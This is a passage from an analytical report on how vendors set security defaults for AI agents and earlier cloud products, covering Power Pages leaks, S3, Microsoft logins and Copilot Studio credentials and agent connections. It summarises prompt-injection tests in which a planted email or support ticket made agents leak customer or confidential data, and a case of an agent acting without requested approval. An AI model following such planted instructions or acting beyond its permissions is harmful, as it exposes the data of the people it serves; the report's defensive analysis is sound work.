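Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

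Many prompts also leave out information the user needs to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the reports cover only failures, they cannot show how often prompts prevent them.

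Yan's participants had no software background, yet those who had to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the wording of the prompts may partly explain the gap, since "Read your private messages" is much easier to judge than a line of code. Seeing only 18 prompts may also have helped Yan's participants.

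### How five commercial agents ask for permission

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products in May and June 2026, before Anthropic changed its defaults. They opened new accounts, gave the agents access to a Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and tried tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

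Four of the five products asked the user for permission at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user for approval by default and offered automated review as a clearly marked option. But the option covered every tool in a session, so a user could not choose automated review for reading files and still approve deletions personally.

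With the setting on "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking the user, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure this. Once Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had access to a folder, the user could not withdraw that access from within the app, and old sessions kept it.

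The researchers could only observe these closed products from outside, and the products change quickly. All five are assistants that people use for themselves, so the findings don't apply directly to tools for building agents that other people will use. The findings show that a setting's name can misrepresent what the software does, and a builder without technical training is unlikely to discover the mismatch.

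### What a default of "ask the user" can do

Defaulting to "ask" offers some protection, since without any prompts all seven of Yan's overreach actions would have gone ahead. A vendor can present "ask" as the cautious default because nothing happens without a person's consent, but it only postpones the decision. The protection depends on how often the prompts appear, how clearly they describe the consequences and whether the person answering has a reason to say no.

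The last condition is a particular problem for an agent that many people share. If Marta's agent asks the person in the conversation, a trainee who requests a colleague's salary will be asked to approve their own request. If it asks Marta, she will get prompts all day from 900 staff and will probably start approving them without reading them. An agent that starts on a trigger may have nobody present to ask.

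Approval steps also tend to focus on changes, whereas Marta's most serious problem is that her agent can read too much. Almost all the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access, although most also said they would never give an agent sensitive data. A prompt before each address change would not protect the salary table, but end-user credentials would, regardless of which prompts anyone approved.

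"Ask" therefore suits rare actions with consequences that a person can recognise, such as sending a message outside the company or deleting a record. It is a poor substitute for limits on the agent's login and data. Under the industry framework described earlier, the application's developer remains accountable when a person approves each plan, so a vendor that sets the default to "ask" could shift responsibility to Marta while giving her little protection.

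## Three defaults that vendors reversed: Power Apps portals, Amazon S3 and Microsoft logins

An approval prompt leaves the decision to whoever answers it. A vendor can instead change the default, as Microsoft and Amazon both did in widely used products before large numbers of non-experts were building agents.

### Power Apps portals

Power Apps is a Microsoft tool for building business software with little or no code. Its portals feature, now called Power Pages, lets an organisation connect a public website to an internal database, for example to let people book vaccinations. Copilot Studio runs on the same platform.

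A portal's builder showed records on a page by making a list, which drew on a table in the database. The builder could also publish the list as a data feed, which other software could read at a separate web address. *By Design* (2021), a report by the cybersecurity company UpGuard, explains how such a feed exposed the data. Microsoft's table permissions, which are rules about who may read a table, kept anonymous visitors out by default. But a list ignored these rules unless the builder switched on "Enable Table Permissions" for that list. This switch was on a different settings tab from the one for the feed, and it was off by default, so a builder who turned on the feed and did nothing else published the list to everyone on the internet.

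Finding an open feed took little skill. Search engines indexed the portals, and adding "/_odata" to a portal's address brought up its lists.

An analyst at UpGuard found the first open feed on 24 May 2021. The company then found more than a thousand publicly readable lists on a few hundred portals. It notified 47 organisations that they were exposing personal information, and put the total at 38 million exposed records. The haulage company J.B. Hunt had exposed more than 250,000 numbers formatted like US Social Security numbers, and Denton County in Texas 632,171 vaccination appointments.

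The 38 million records covered fewer than 38 million people. For example, two lists on Indiana's main portal held about 1.09 million records covering 749,618 people. It is also unclear how much of the data was misused. Indiana eventually confirmed from access logs that only UpGuard had downloaded its data, but it had to get those logs from Microsoft because customers could not see them directly.

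UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft's security team on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft decided that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case. It had a point, since the documentation accurately described what would happen if a builder left table permissions off. Microsoft later told Healthcare IT News that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way (Jercich, *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*). The chief information officer of Indiana's health department signed a certificate confirming that the state had misconfigured the portal, but a few days later Indiana publicly accused UpGuard of improper access.

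Two of UpGuard's findings make it hard to blame the builders alone. Several government bodies had reviewed their portals' security and missed the problem. Microsoft's own teams had also made the mistake, and one of their portals, for questions about pay, exposed the names, email addresses and employee numbers of 332,000 people on Microsoft's payroll. If Microsoft's staff could overlook the switch, a clerk in a county health department had little chance of noticing it. Who built each portal is mostly unknown, but Microsoft sold the product to non-programmers as well as developers.

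The case also weakens the objection that a vendor cannot know what its customers are building. No single setting suits every table, because a vaccination portal needs some public data, such as clinic addresses, and some private data, such as patient names. But UpGuard found a list of medical appointments under the same technical name on four portals, and inferred that the list came from Microsoft's own catalogue. Microsoft could have predicted that a table designed for medical appointments would contain private information.

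Microsoft released a tool that checks a Power Apps portal for open lists, and it changed the default. According to Microsoft's notice of the change, every form and list on newly created sites now enforced table permissions, regardless of how the old switch was set. On existing sites, ordinary forms and lists stayed as they were, but lists with a data feed, the feature that had leaked, needed suitable permissions before the feed would work. Microsoft applied this requirement to existing sites even though it could stop some feeds from working.

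Microsoft later added more restrictions. From October 2022, new sites were private until somebody made them public, and at launch administrators could do this by default but ordinary builders could not. Microsoft also stopped offering the data feeds on new sites and scheduled their removal from all sites for April 2024. It said it was retiring the feeds because they used an obsolete protocol, and did not mention the leaks.

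### More leaks from the same product in 2026

The default has reversed since 2021. According to Microsoft's *Configuring table permissions*, Power Pages automatically restricts access to database records, and a builder has to grant access to each group of users. Yet in the summer of 2026, an extortion group called ExfilSquad began publishing data that probably came from Power Pages sites.

*Researchers Confirm ExfilSquad's Access to Sensitive Data* (Maundrill, 2026) says the group released a reported 27 million records from 13 organisations, including the City of Atlanta and the public schools of Washington, DC. *UK Cybercrime Journal* (BushidoToken, 2026) lists about 600,000 records of parents and staff from a UK Department for Education help portal. The group also took contact details for more than 100,000 police officers, police staff and criminal justice professionals from a police legal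 database.

The security company Fortra examined samples of the data and judged them genuine. Maundrill reports that Fortra's "leading theory" is that the victims' sites let the public read database tables. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, attributes the thefts in its *Cybersecurity Alert* to table permissions that gave far too much access to the "Anonymous Users" role, which covers any visitor who has not logged in. FINRA found no sign of a flaw in the software, and notes that Microsoft's documentation advises against giving this role such permissions on public sites. Costello (2024), a researcher at a company that sells security for such products, had already described the mistake in a December 2024 post, *Microsoft Power Pages*.

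In 2021 a table leaked because its builder had not taken an extra step, whereas in 2026, if FINRA is right, somebody had given anonymous visitors permission to read the data. A safe default protects people who leave it alone, but it can't protect a builder who opens a table without understanding who "anonymous users" are. A builder might well do this because a page shows visitors no data until the permission is granted.

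The available permissions may have made the problem worse. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced finer controls for Power Pages, using the example of a table of free, standard and premium events. Previously, if the table had no link to customer accounts or contacts, a builder could give anonymous visitors access to the whole table or none of it. The new controls can limit visitors to the free events, but customers have to opt in, so a builder who never hears of the controls still has only those two options.

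Researchers found the 47 organisations in 2021 by searching for open portals, whereas ExfilSquad picked its 13 victims for extortion, so comparing the totals reveals little about whether leaks have become rarer. It is also unclear how many of the affected sites were created before the default changed. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the new default failed.

FINRA's figure of more than 10,000 "potentially vulnerable" sites needs correcting. According to Maundrill, Fortra found over 10,000 possible Power Pages sites that the public could reach. Most public websites are meant to be reachable, so the figure measures how widely organisations use the product, not how many sites leak data.

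### Amazon S3

Amazon S3 is an AWS storage service where customers keep files in containers called buckets. Many of these customers are programmers and IT staff, so S3 is a test of whether technical training is enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

New S3 buckets have always been private by default, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. An owner could make a bucket public by editing its access control list, which records who may use a bucket or file, or by attaching a policy, which is a more flexible set of rules.

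Owners did this by mistake for years. The security company Rapid7 (2018) says it wrote about the problem as early as 2013. TechTarget reported that customers had inadvertently exposed millions of personal records by late 2018, and that it was unclear how many of these exposures had led to crimes.

Customers took most of the blame for the S3 leaks. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* calls the leaks a big issue but "not Amazon's fault", because buckets are private by default. AWS's own division of duties also makes customers responsible for how they configure the service.

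AWS began by giving customers more information. In November 2017 it added tools for checking permissions, marked public buckets with a banner and moved them to the top of the list on the main S3 screen. About a year later, TechTarget concluded that "none of this seemed to work."

There are several likely reasons. A banner on a web page reaches only people who visit the page, and many companies create buckets with scripts. The banner appears only after the bucket is open, so it can shorten a leak but not prevent one. It also marks every public bucket the same way, including those that should be public, such as ones that hold images for a company's website. A customer with 50 such buckets will learn to ignore the banner, much as people in the permission studies came to ignore prompts. The employee who sees the warning may also not know what the bucket contains, and may be reluctant to close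 a bucket that another team set up.

In November 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access for S3 to curb what AWSInsider (2018) describes as a "rash of data leaks". An administrator can apply its four settings to one bucket or a whole account. The settings can cancel existing public access and block new attempts to grant it. An employee can still write a policy that would open a bucket, but the policy has no effect while the block is on.

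AWS turned the block on by default in stages. From 2018, it applied to buckets that people created through the S3 website, but not to those created by scripts and other software (AWS, 2022). In December 2022, AWS announced in *Heads-Up* that the block would cover all new buckets, however customers created them. The change began on 5 April 2023, and AWS (2023) confirmed on 28 April that it applied in every region.

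Someone who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block first, or they get an error when they try to grant access. Removing the block also requires a separate permission, which a company can withhold from most of its staff. AWS (2022) expected only a few applications to need public buckets and said their owners must "deliberately configure" them.

The 2023 change therefore left buckets as private as before but made them harder to make public by accident. Other vendors can call a product "private by default" even if a single careless edit makes everything public. The overdraft rule failed partly because banks made opting out so easy. A vendor can do the opposite, as Amazon did with S3, by requiring a separate step before a dangerous change.

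AWS's announcement gives no count of exposed buckets, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company also left existing buckets unchanged, including those that customers had opened by mistake before 2023 and never noticed, so an administrator has to fix them. A company that knows about the problem can now use one policy to impose the block on every account in its organisation, which covers both old and new buckets.

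### Microsoft logins

Microsoft also changed the default sign-in for its business services, such as Microsoft 365. Staff used to need only a password unless an administrator turned on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

Only about 11% of Microsoft's business users used multi-factor authentication in January 2020, and attackers exploited this. Microsoft engineers told a security conference early that year that attackers had taken over about 1.2 million business accounts in January, roughly 0.5% of the total. They said that 99.9% of the compromised accounts they tracked did not use multi-factor authentication.

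Microsoft's shared responsibility model makes customers responsible for accounts and access. Under that model, administrators who had not turned the protection on were at fault. But a small firm's administrator may be an office manager who has never heard of the setting.

From October 2019 Microsoft turned on "security defaults" for newly created organisations. These settings require everyone to register for multi-factor authentication and block older sign-in methods that cannot require a second proof of identity. Administrators can switch them off. In May 2022 Microsoft announced that it would extend the defaults to existing organisations that had not set up comparable protection, starting with those least likely to be disrupted. It would first notify administrators, who could refuse. Microsoft expected this to protect another 60 million accounts.

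In the same announcement, Microsoft said that more than 30 million organisations already had security defaults and that most left them on, as the research on defaults would predict. These organisations were compromised 80% less than Microsoft's business customers overall.

The 80% figure does not come from a controlled comparison, in which Microsoft would turn the package on for some organisations and leave it off for similar ones. Organisations with security defaults were mostly new, so they probably had fewer forgotten accounts and less old software. Large companies tend to write their own login rules, so many of the most attractive targets were not in the group. Any organisation that switched the package off, perhaps because it relied on the older sign-in methods that attackers favour, also left the group. The package also made two changes at once, and the figure does not separate their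 effects.

The 99.9% figure has a different weakness. If 89% of users had no multi-factor authentication, about 89% of compromised accounts would have lacked it even if it were useless. Still, the two percentages imply that accounts with multi-factor authentication were more than 100 times less likely to be compromised. Some of that difference must reflect more careful users and better-run companies, since those who turned it on had chosen to, but it is hard to believe that carefulness explains a difference that large. Multi-factor authentication almost certainly works, but it is much less clear how much of the 80% came from Microsoft's change of default.

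### Old accounts and outside pressure

Vendors tend to protect new customers first. AWS left existing buckets unchanged, and Microsoft took more than two and a half years to begin extending its login protection to older organisations. A stricter default breaks nothing on a new account, but closing an old bucket could take down a working website. The vendor may also not know whether a customer chose a loose setting or never looked at it.

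That caution leaves existing exposure in place. Under a rule that covers only new agents, an agent that went live last year and whose builder has since changed jobs would keep its old settings. But vendors can also change existing settings. Microsoft changed its data feeds on all portals at once, and for logins it selected customers who had no comparable protection, warned them and let them refuse. When an agent vendor announces a safer default, it is worth checking whether existing agents get it too.

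It is less clear that vendors act only after bad publicity. S3 fits best, since AWS introduced its block on public access after years of reported leaks and made it the default for all new buckets a decade after Rapid7's first warning. Microsoft changed the portals' default before UpGuard published its report on 23 August 2021, but after UpGuard had begun alerting Microsoft's customers, including state governments. The pressure came from those customers and perhaps from the prospect of publication. There was no comparable scandal over logins, and Microsoft justified that change with its own records of compromised accounts.

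In all three cases, though, the vendor acted after it could see the harm. Microsoft and Amazon could see their customers' settings the whole time, and Microsoft could have searched its own service for open feeds more easily than UpGuard could from outside. Legal duties to ship software with safe settings mostly came later, so the vendors could largely choose when to act. Microsoft faced few obstacles once it decided to change the portals. It called their behaviour intentional on 29 June and had a new default ready, or nearly ready, within eight weeks.

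## Microsoft Copilot Studio, 2023 to 2026

Just over two years after the Power Apps portals leak, Microsoft released Copilot Studio on the same platform. It grew out of Power Virtual Agents, an older tool for building scripted chatbots. Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) reports that 50,000 organisations had used it by July 2024, and Zenity's *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* cites a later Microsoft figure of more than 230,000.

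Much of the outside evidence about Copilot Studio's defaults comes from security companies with something to sell, including Pluto Security, BeyondTrust, AppOmni and Zenity, which sells protection that runs inside Copilot Studio. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), by an independent writer on Microsoft's business software, expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but calls one of Zenity's "sobering". Zenity had copied an agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, and a single email made the copy send customer data to an outsider. The email worked by prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text the agent reads.

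Zenity ran that test on its own copy, so the test shows that such a leak can happen but not how often it does. Microsoft's documentation confirms several of the defaults these companies complain about, which suggests that the companies' commercial interest affects what they emphasize more than the accuracy of their claims.

### Who has to log in

In August 2024 Zenity's Michael Bargury, a former security architect at Microsoft, told a security conference how easily people could build unsafe bots with Copilot Studio. The first version was "way overpermissioned", he told Dark Reading. Anyone could use many of the bots without logging in. A builder could also put their own identity into a bot, which let strangers use it with the builder's access. Bargury's team found tens of thousands of open bots by searching the web.

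That number is hard to interpret. Many companies want a bot on their public website to answer questions about deliveries or opening hours, and such a bot has to be open to strangers. Nobody has published how many of the bots could reach private data.

Bargury said Microsoft had since fixed the problems and given administrators new controls, including one that stops builders from making public bots. By February 2026, when Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes in agents, agents required users to log in by default. A builder who chooses "No authentication" now gets one warning while designing the agent and another when publishing it.

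The date of the change is unclear, and it may not have applied to every agent. According to Microsoft's February post, agents end up open because builders turn the login off for a test, think it is optional, or leave it in its default state. The last reason makes sense only if some agents started without a login. Older agents may therefore still be open because nobody changed the setting.

Turning the login off for a test also has lasting effects, because the builder has to remember to turn it back on and publish the agent again. Copilot Studio gives builders a demo website where colleagues can try an agent, and without a login anyone who has the link can use it. Microsoft describes the site as a testing space, but Pluto Security reported in May 2026 that it had found three live company agents on such sites within seconds. Pluto lists the open demo website among Copilot Studio's loose defaults.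 This probably doesn't contradict Microsoft, since the site is open only after somebody has chosen to do without a login.

Administrators have waited a long time for a reliable way to require a login. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of one in May 2025. According to *Manage agent security with enhanced admin controls* on cloudscout.one, which tracks Microsoft's notices to customers, about two weeks later the company postponed the general release of controls that included a ban on anonymous access. The release had been due on 16 June 2025.

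In June 2026 the administrator's control over login methods was still in preview, but it had a new option, the strictest yet. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* explains that under some login methods a visitor sees a greeting before signing in. The builder writes that greeting and could put internal information in it. The new option allows only a login method that shows nothing until the visitor has signed in.

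The control also covers agents that are already running. Any agent that doesn't comply stops responding until its builder changes it, so Microsoft advises administrators to count the affected agents before applying the control. It recommends the strictest option from the start for any new environment (a separate workspace with its own rules) that holds only agents for employees. But administrators have to know about the option and choose it themselves.

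Microsoft has described all this as part of a wider commitment to security. A product is "secure by default" if it ships in its safer configuration, so that the user must act to loosen it. Under that heading, Microsoft's May 2025 announcement listed automatic protection against prompt injection and a label that shows builders how well protected each agent is. The automatic protection fits the definition, but the label only gives information. The announcement listed the login requirements separately, among the options for administrators.

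Requiring users to log in keeps out strangers but not colleagues. Copilot Studio lite, a simpler version of the product, lets every user share an agent with the whole organisation unless an administrator restricts this, according to an October 2025 notice in itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*. How much those colleagues can see through the agent depends on whose login its tools use.

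### How maker credentials pass on access

Suppose Marta builds her HR agent in Copilot Studio and chooses maker credentials for its database tool.

1. Marta adds the tool and signs in to the database. Copilot Studio stores the connection.
2. She publishes the agent in Microsoft Teams, where a trainee logs in and asks what a colleague earns.
3. The model outputs a call to the database tool, and Copilot Studio runs it through Marta's stored connection.
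4. The database checks whether Marta may see the salary. She may, so it returns the figure.
5. The agent shows the figure to the trainee.

Nobody has broken into anything. The trainee logged in properly and the database checked permissions, but it checked Marta's.

With end-user credentials, Copilot Studio would prompt the trainee to sign in to the database before running the call, or use a session already open. The database would then reject the request. Microsoft tells administrators that an agent is "by design" unable to do what its user is not allowed to do.

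BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of a bot in the workplace chat service Slack that answers questions about tickets in the project-tracking software Jira. If the bot uses its maker's login and everyone in Slack can reach it, even guest subcontractors whom the company normally limits to a few channels can read the tickets.

### Conflicting accounts of the default

In its February 2026 post, Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of which login a new tool uses. It says that tools use end-user credentials by default and that a builder who switches to maker credentials gets a warning. But in the same part of the post, it says builders may end up with maker credentials because they are "the default setting of certain tools", which it does not name.

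BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart contradicted the first of those statements in a June 2026 interview. According to TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, he said that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's own login for a tool's connection. BeyondTrust's own article more cautiously says that Copilot Studio "often selects" maker credentials.

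One of the exceptions is computer use, a tool that operates a Windows computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Microsoft's documentation labels maker credentials as the default for this tool, and Pluto found the same in May 2026.

For ordinary connections to other companies' services, reports from two users support Microsoft's account of the default. In November 2025 It Ain't Boring, a blog by someone who builds with these tools, described a tool set to end-user credentials that kept asking its maker to sign in, however often they did so. In January 2026 Duffy (2026) wanted an agent to answer colleagues' questions with data from ServiceNow, a system for managing workplace requests, through Duffy's own read-only access. Duffy got it to work only by changing the tool to maker credentials. Neither user says outright which setting a new tool started with, but neither would have needed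 to switch if maker credentials had been the default.

Most likely, by late 2025 ordinary tools used end-user credentials by default, while computer use, and perhaps some other tools, used maker credentials. If so, Maxwell-Stewart's statement is too broad. It may describe older agents, or the tools that BeyondTrust happened to test. Two users' reports aren't enough to establish the default for every connection, but Microsoft could settle the question by publishing a list.

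The word "default" also covers two settings here: the login that a new tool starts with, and what the administrator allows. A new tool starts with the stricter login, but according to Microsoft's documentation, builders may choose either kind unless an administrator intervenes. Both users switched to the looser one, the first because signing in kept failing and the second because colleagues needed data they could not get through their own accounts. Each had a working agent as soon as they switched.

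### Why administrators can't simply block maker credentials

Microsoft has built a switch that lets an administrator forbid maker credentials. It is off by default, and its planned general release slipped by almost a year. Microsoft first announced a preview for early August 2025 and a general release for that autumn, in a notice reposted by the IT services firm itelio. Handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* reproduces a notice that set the release date at 19 September 2025. Later notices, both reported on itelio's site, moved it to 30 October and then to 25 August 2026. In July, Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) still listed the switch as in development. It is unclear whether Microsoft met the August date.

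The delay mattered less than these dates suggest, because the preview began on 3 September 2025, according to Microsoft's release plan. But Microsoft says preview features aren't meant for production use, so a cautious company would have had to wait.

Turning on even the finished switch can break agents. For example, an agent might file invoices at two in the morning. A timer starts it, the model outputs a call to the accounting system, and Copilot Studio has to find a login for that call. With maker credentials, it uses the stored connection. With the switch on, a person has to sign in, and the call fails because nobody is there. Microsoft warns that scheduled and autonomous agents will stop working for this reason and that every trigger must then involve an active user.

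The switch applies to every agent in an environment, new or existing. Users of existing agents will have to sign in to each connected service at their next conversation. An administrator who wants to protect staff data without stopping the invoices has to keep the two agents in different environments. A large company may already do this, but a small firm with everything in one environment has to reorganise first or leave the switch off.

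Microsoft therefore has a good reason not to turn the block on for everyone, since doing so would stop scheduled agents at thousands of companies at once. That reason is weaker for agents that only answer people in a chat, because a user is always present. Microsoft can tell these agents apart from scheduled ones because its software runs the triggers.

A newer control targets the problem more precisely. In July 2026 Microsoft announced a check for credential oversharing, with a preview from 24 July, as itelio reported. When a builder designs, publishes or shares an agent, the check detects whether it relies on maker credentials or other logins not meant for reuse, and can stop the builder from sharing it. General release was due in September 2026, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026).

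This check fits the risk better than a ban. An agent that runs on Marta's login is a danger only once she shares it, and the check would apply only then. Microsoft's notice doesn't specify whether the check is on by default, or whether it always blocks sharing or sometimes only warns. If builders can dismiss the check, it will probably do little more than the warnings Copilot Studio already shows.

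Microsoft is also developing a third kind of login. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announced in October 2026 that agents could have their own accounts. The next month, Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* explained that supported agents can have a Microsoft 365 account and a place in the organisation chart, with permissions limited to what the account needs. Such an account is close to the dedicated service account that OWASP recommends, and would let the invoice agent run at night without using a person's login.

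KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that, as of late November 2026, every new agent also gets an identity in Entra, Microsoft's login system, and that customers can't opt out. Having an identity does not by itself change the login that a tool uses. An agent's own account still gives everyone who talks to the agent the same access. If somebody lets that account read the whole salary table, the trainee can get the figure as easily as with Marta's login. But an administrator can see the agent's permissions in one place and reduce them without affecting anyone's work.

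### Agents that can use other agents

In May 2025, Microsoft introduced Connected Agents in Copilot Studio, which lets one agent hand a job to another. If one agent is already set up to send official emails, a second agent can use it for that job. Programmers reuse code in the same way, by writing it once and calling it wherever they need it.

Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* points out that every new agent lets other agents connect to it by default. Its example is a customer-support agent that sends email from the company's support address. The sending tool has to use the builder's connection because the messages should come from the company, not from whoever is chatting. An employee about to leave connects another agent to it and sends messages that appear official. Zenity found that Copilot Studio did not show the builder which agents had connected, and that the support agent's activity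 log recorded nothing when another agent called it.

Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, repeated the finding in December 2025 and wrote that any agent in the same environment could use a connectable agent's tools. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* confirms that agents accept connections by default, but it includes a condition that Underhill omits: whoever connects to an agent must own it or have had it shared with them. Zenity mentions sharing with editing rights, while Microsoft's wording might also cover people who can only use the agent. If it does, an agent shared with the whole company would be open to every builder in its environment.

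Zenity's advice to treat every connectable agent as open to the entire internet therefore overstates the exposure. A stranger could reach Marta's agent this way only if somebody with access to it connected it to a public agent. The advice makes more sense as a rule for builders, because they had no way to see whether anyone had made such a connection.

Microsoft's documentation presents the setting as normal behaviour. Having it on by default is harder to defend than the delay over maker credentials, because turning it off would do little harm. Builders who want other agents to use their agent already know that, and could turn the setting on with one switch. Most builders of a simple HR bot will never need the feature and may never learn that it exists.

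Connections also carry risks in the other direction. According to Pluto Security, when two people build an agent together, either can attach another agent to it. The attached agent's answers reach users without a label showing their source, and someone with only the ordinary builder's role cannot read the instructions of an agent a colleague attached. Marta could be named as the owner of an agent whose answers somebody else had partly written.

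### ServiceNow's version of the same default

In Copilot Studio a person has to link two agents, but ServiceNow's Now Assist can find a suitable agent for a task at runtime. AppOmni described three conditions for this in November 2025: the language model must support discovery, the agents must belong to the same team, and each must be "discoverable". All three held by default. Agents published to the same channel joined the same team automatically, often without anyone noticing.

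Aaron Costello, who had warned about Power Pages permissions a year earlier, ran a test with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. As a user with few rights, he filed a support ticket that contained hidden instructions. When an administrator later asked an agent to sort the ticket, the system passed part of the work to a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello could read.

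These agents normally run with the access of the person who starts the conversation, as Microsoft recommends. This did not help here because that person was an administrator. End-user credentials stop a trainee from borrowing Marta's access, but a trainee's text can still steer an agent while Marta is using it.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Microsoft had given the same answer about its portals in 2021 before it changed the default. Costello was worried because the behaviour was intended. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

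ServiceNow did choose the safer default for one related setting. Customers can require a person's approval before individual tools run, and a system-wide override that would cancel those requirements is off by default. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and putting agents with different jobs on separate teams. Separating the agents is probably more dependable, because it doesn't rely on someone reading each request carefully.

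### What tools may do without asking

Copilot Studio's defaults for individual tools are looser than its defaults for logging in. Builders often connect outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents. According to Pluto Security, a switch that allows every tool in a connection is on by default, so Marta would get the delete tool along with the lookup tool she wanted. The setting that makes an agent ask its user before running a tool is set to "No" by default.

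The selection can also change after the builder has approved it. Copilot Studio fetches MCP tool descriptions again for each new chat, and the model uses them to decide which tools to call. If the company that runs the connection rewrites a description, the agent uses the new version and the builder gets no notice.

Computer use has the most permissive defaults. The tool entered preview in May 2025 and became generally available on 7 May 2026. It lets an agent work with any program a person could use, including old ones it can't connect to any other way. Pluto published this comparison the same month.

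| Setting | Default | Pluto's recommendation for live agents |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and applications the agent may use | Any | A list of approved addresses |
| Login | Maker credentials | End-user credentials |
| Where the tool runs | A browser that Microsoft hosts | Computers that the customer manages |
| Asks the user before running | No | Yes |
| How long screenshots last | Indefinitely | Scheduled deletion |

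Microsoft's documentation, written during the preview, confirms the first two defaults. Microsoft warns that if a builder shares an agent that uses maker credentials, anyone who uses it "can act with the original author's access on the configured machine". On the same page, Microsoft recommends limiting the tool to trusted websites for security, although this is not the default.

Microsoft's reason for the choice of login is that computer use works best in agents that run in the background. Those agents need a stored login for the same reason as the invoice agent. Two of Pluto's recommendations, end-user credentials and a question before each run, are good advice for agents that people talk to but would make no sense for background agents, so a single default can't serve both kinds.

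Letting agents visit any website by default is harder to justify. A vendor can't know which sites an agent will need, but Microsoft tells builders to write the full address of every site into the agent's instructions. The software could extract those addresses and offer them as the starting list of allowed sites. Builders would then add other sites as needed, instead of having to remember to restrict access.

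Microsoft's writing tips for builders also discourage caution. One sample instruction tells the agent to submit a form and adds, "No need to ask for permission." That makes sense for a routine form, but beginners copy examples and may reuse the line in agents that should ask first.

Microsoft built one protection that fails safely. When the software detects instructions that might be an attempt to hijack the agent, it emails a reviewer and stops the run if nobody answers in time. The reviewer needs to be the person who started the run, because others probably can't see what the agent was doing.

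The screenshots go into Microsoft's database for the environment, where Pluto found that several common technical roles can view all of them. A screenshot hides a password as the agent types it, but Pluto found the same password in plain text in the saved record of the model's reasoning. Pluto found no setting that would prevent this. A builder can reduce the risk by keeping passwords out of what the agent types, but would first have to know about the reasoning record.

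### One help-desk agent and ten mistakes

Microsoft's February 2026 post lists ten mistakes that its security staff see in real organisations. The second column shows the protection that Copilot Studio provides by default, and the third shows what Microsoft expects the customer to do.

| Mistake | Protection already in place | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an agent with the whole organisation | Login by default, warnings | Set sharing limits |
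| No login | Login by default, warnings | Forbid open agents |
| Risky direct web requests | None listed | Restrict the tool, teach builders |
| Email that could carry data out | Some scanning for prompt injection | Restrict email tools, add approvals |
| Unused agents and connections | None listed | Review the inventory |
| Maker credentials | End-user credentials for most tools, warnings | Block maker credentials |
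| Passwords written into the agent | None listed | Store them in a secure vault |
| Unreviewed MCP tools | Connections pass through managed connectors | Restrict and review them |
| No instructions for the model | Scanning for prompt injection | Write clear instructions |
| Agents whose owner has left | None listed | Find and retire them |

The post is based on what Microsoft has observed but gives no numbers, so readers can't tell which of the ten mistakes is most common. It is also a guide to Microsoft's own security product, Defender, which can search for each mistake. Administrators do most of the work in the third column, but builders do some of it, and they may never have heard of a secure vault.

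To show how the mistakes combine, Microsoft describes a worker on a support team who builds a help-desk agent. The worker connects it to a company database through MCP so it can look up customer details, then decides the agent doesn't need a login because only colleagues will use it. The agent goes live without a review, and the security team gets no alert. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten problems, but doesn't say which.

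The agent has no login, so anyone with the link can use it, and nobody has reviewed its database connection. Less obviously, the agent will presumably reach the database through the account of the worker who built it, because end-user credentials require a signed-in user. By skipping the login for convenience, the worker also decided, without noticing, whose access the agent uses. If the worker changes jobs, the agent could end up unused or without an owner while its connection still works.

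Today the worker would see warnings about the missing login and the maker credentials. This is an improvement on 2023, when, by Bargury's account, many bots were open. But each warning describes only one setting, and the worker could dismiss the first by reasoning that only colleagues have the link. The worker would see no warning that the two settings together let anyone with the link read customer records.

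The platform could instead block the combination. Pluto found that Microsoft already does this for computer use, which will not run on an agent without a login. Pluto found no such limit on any other tool, so an agent like the help-desk one could still query its database for a stranger.

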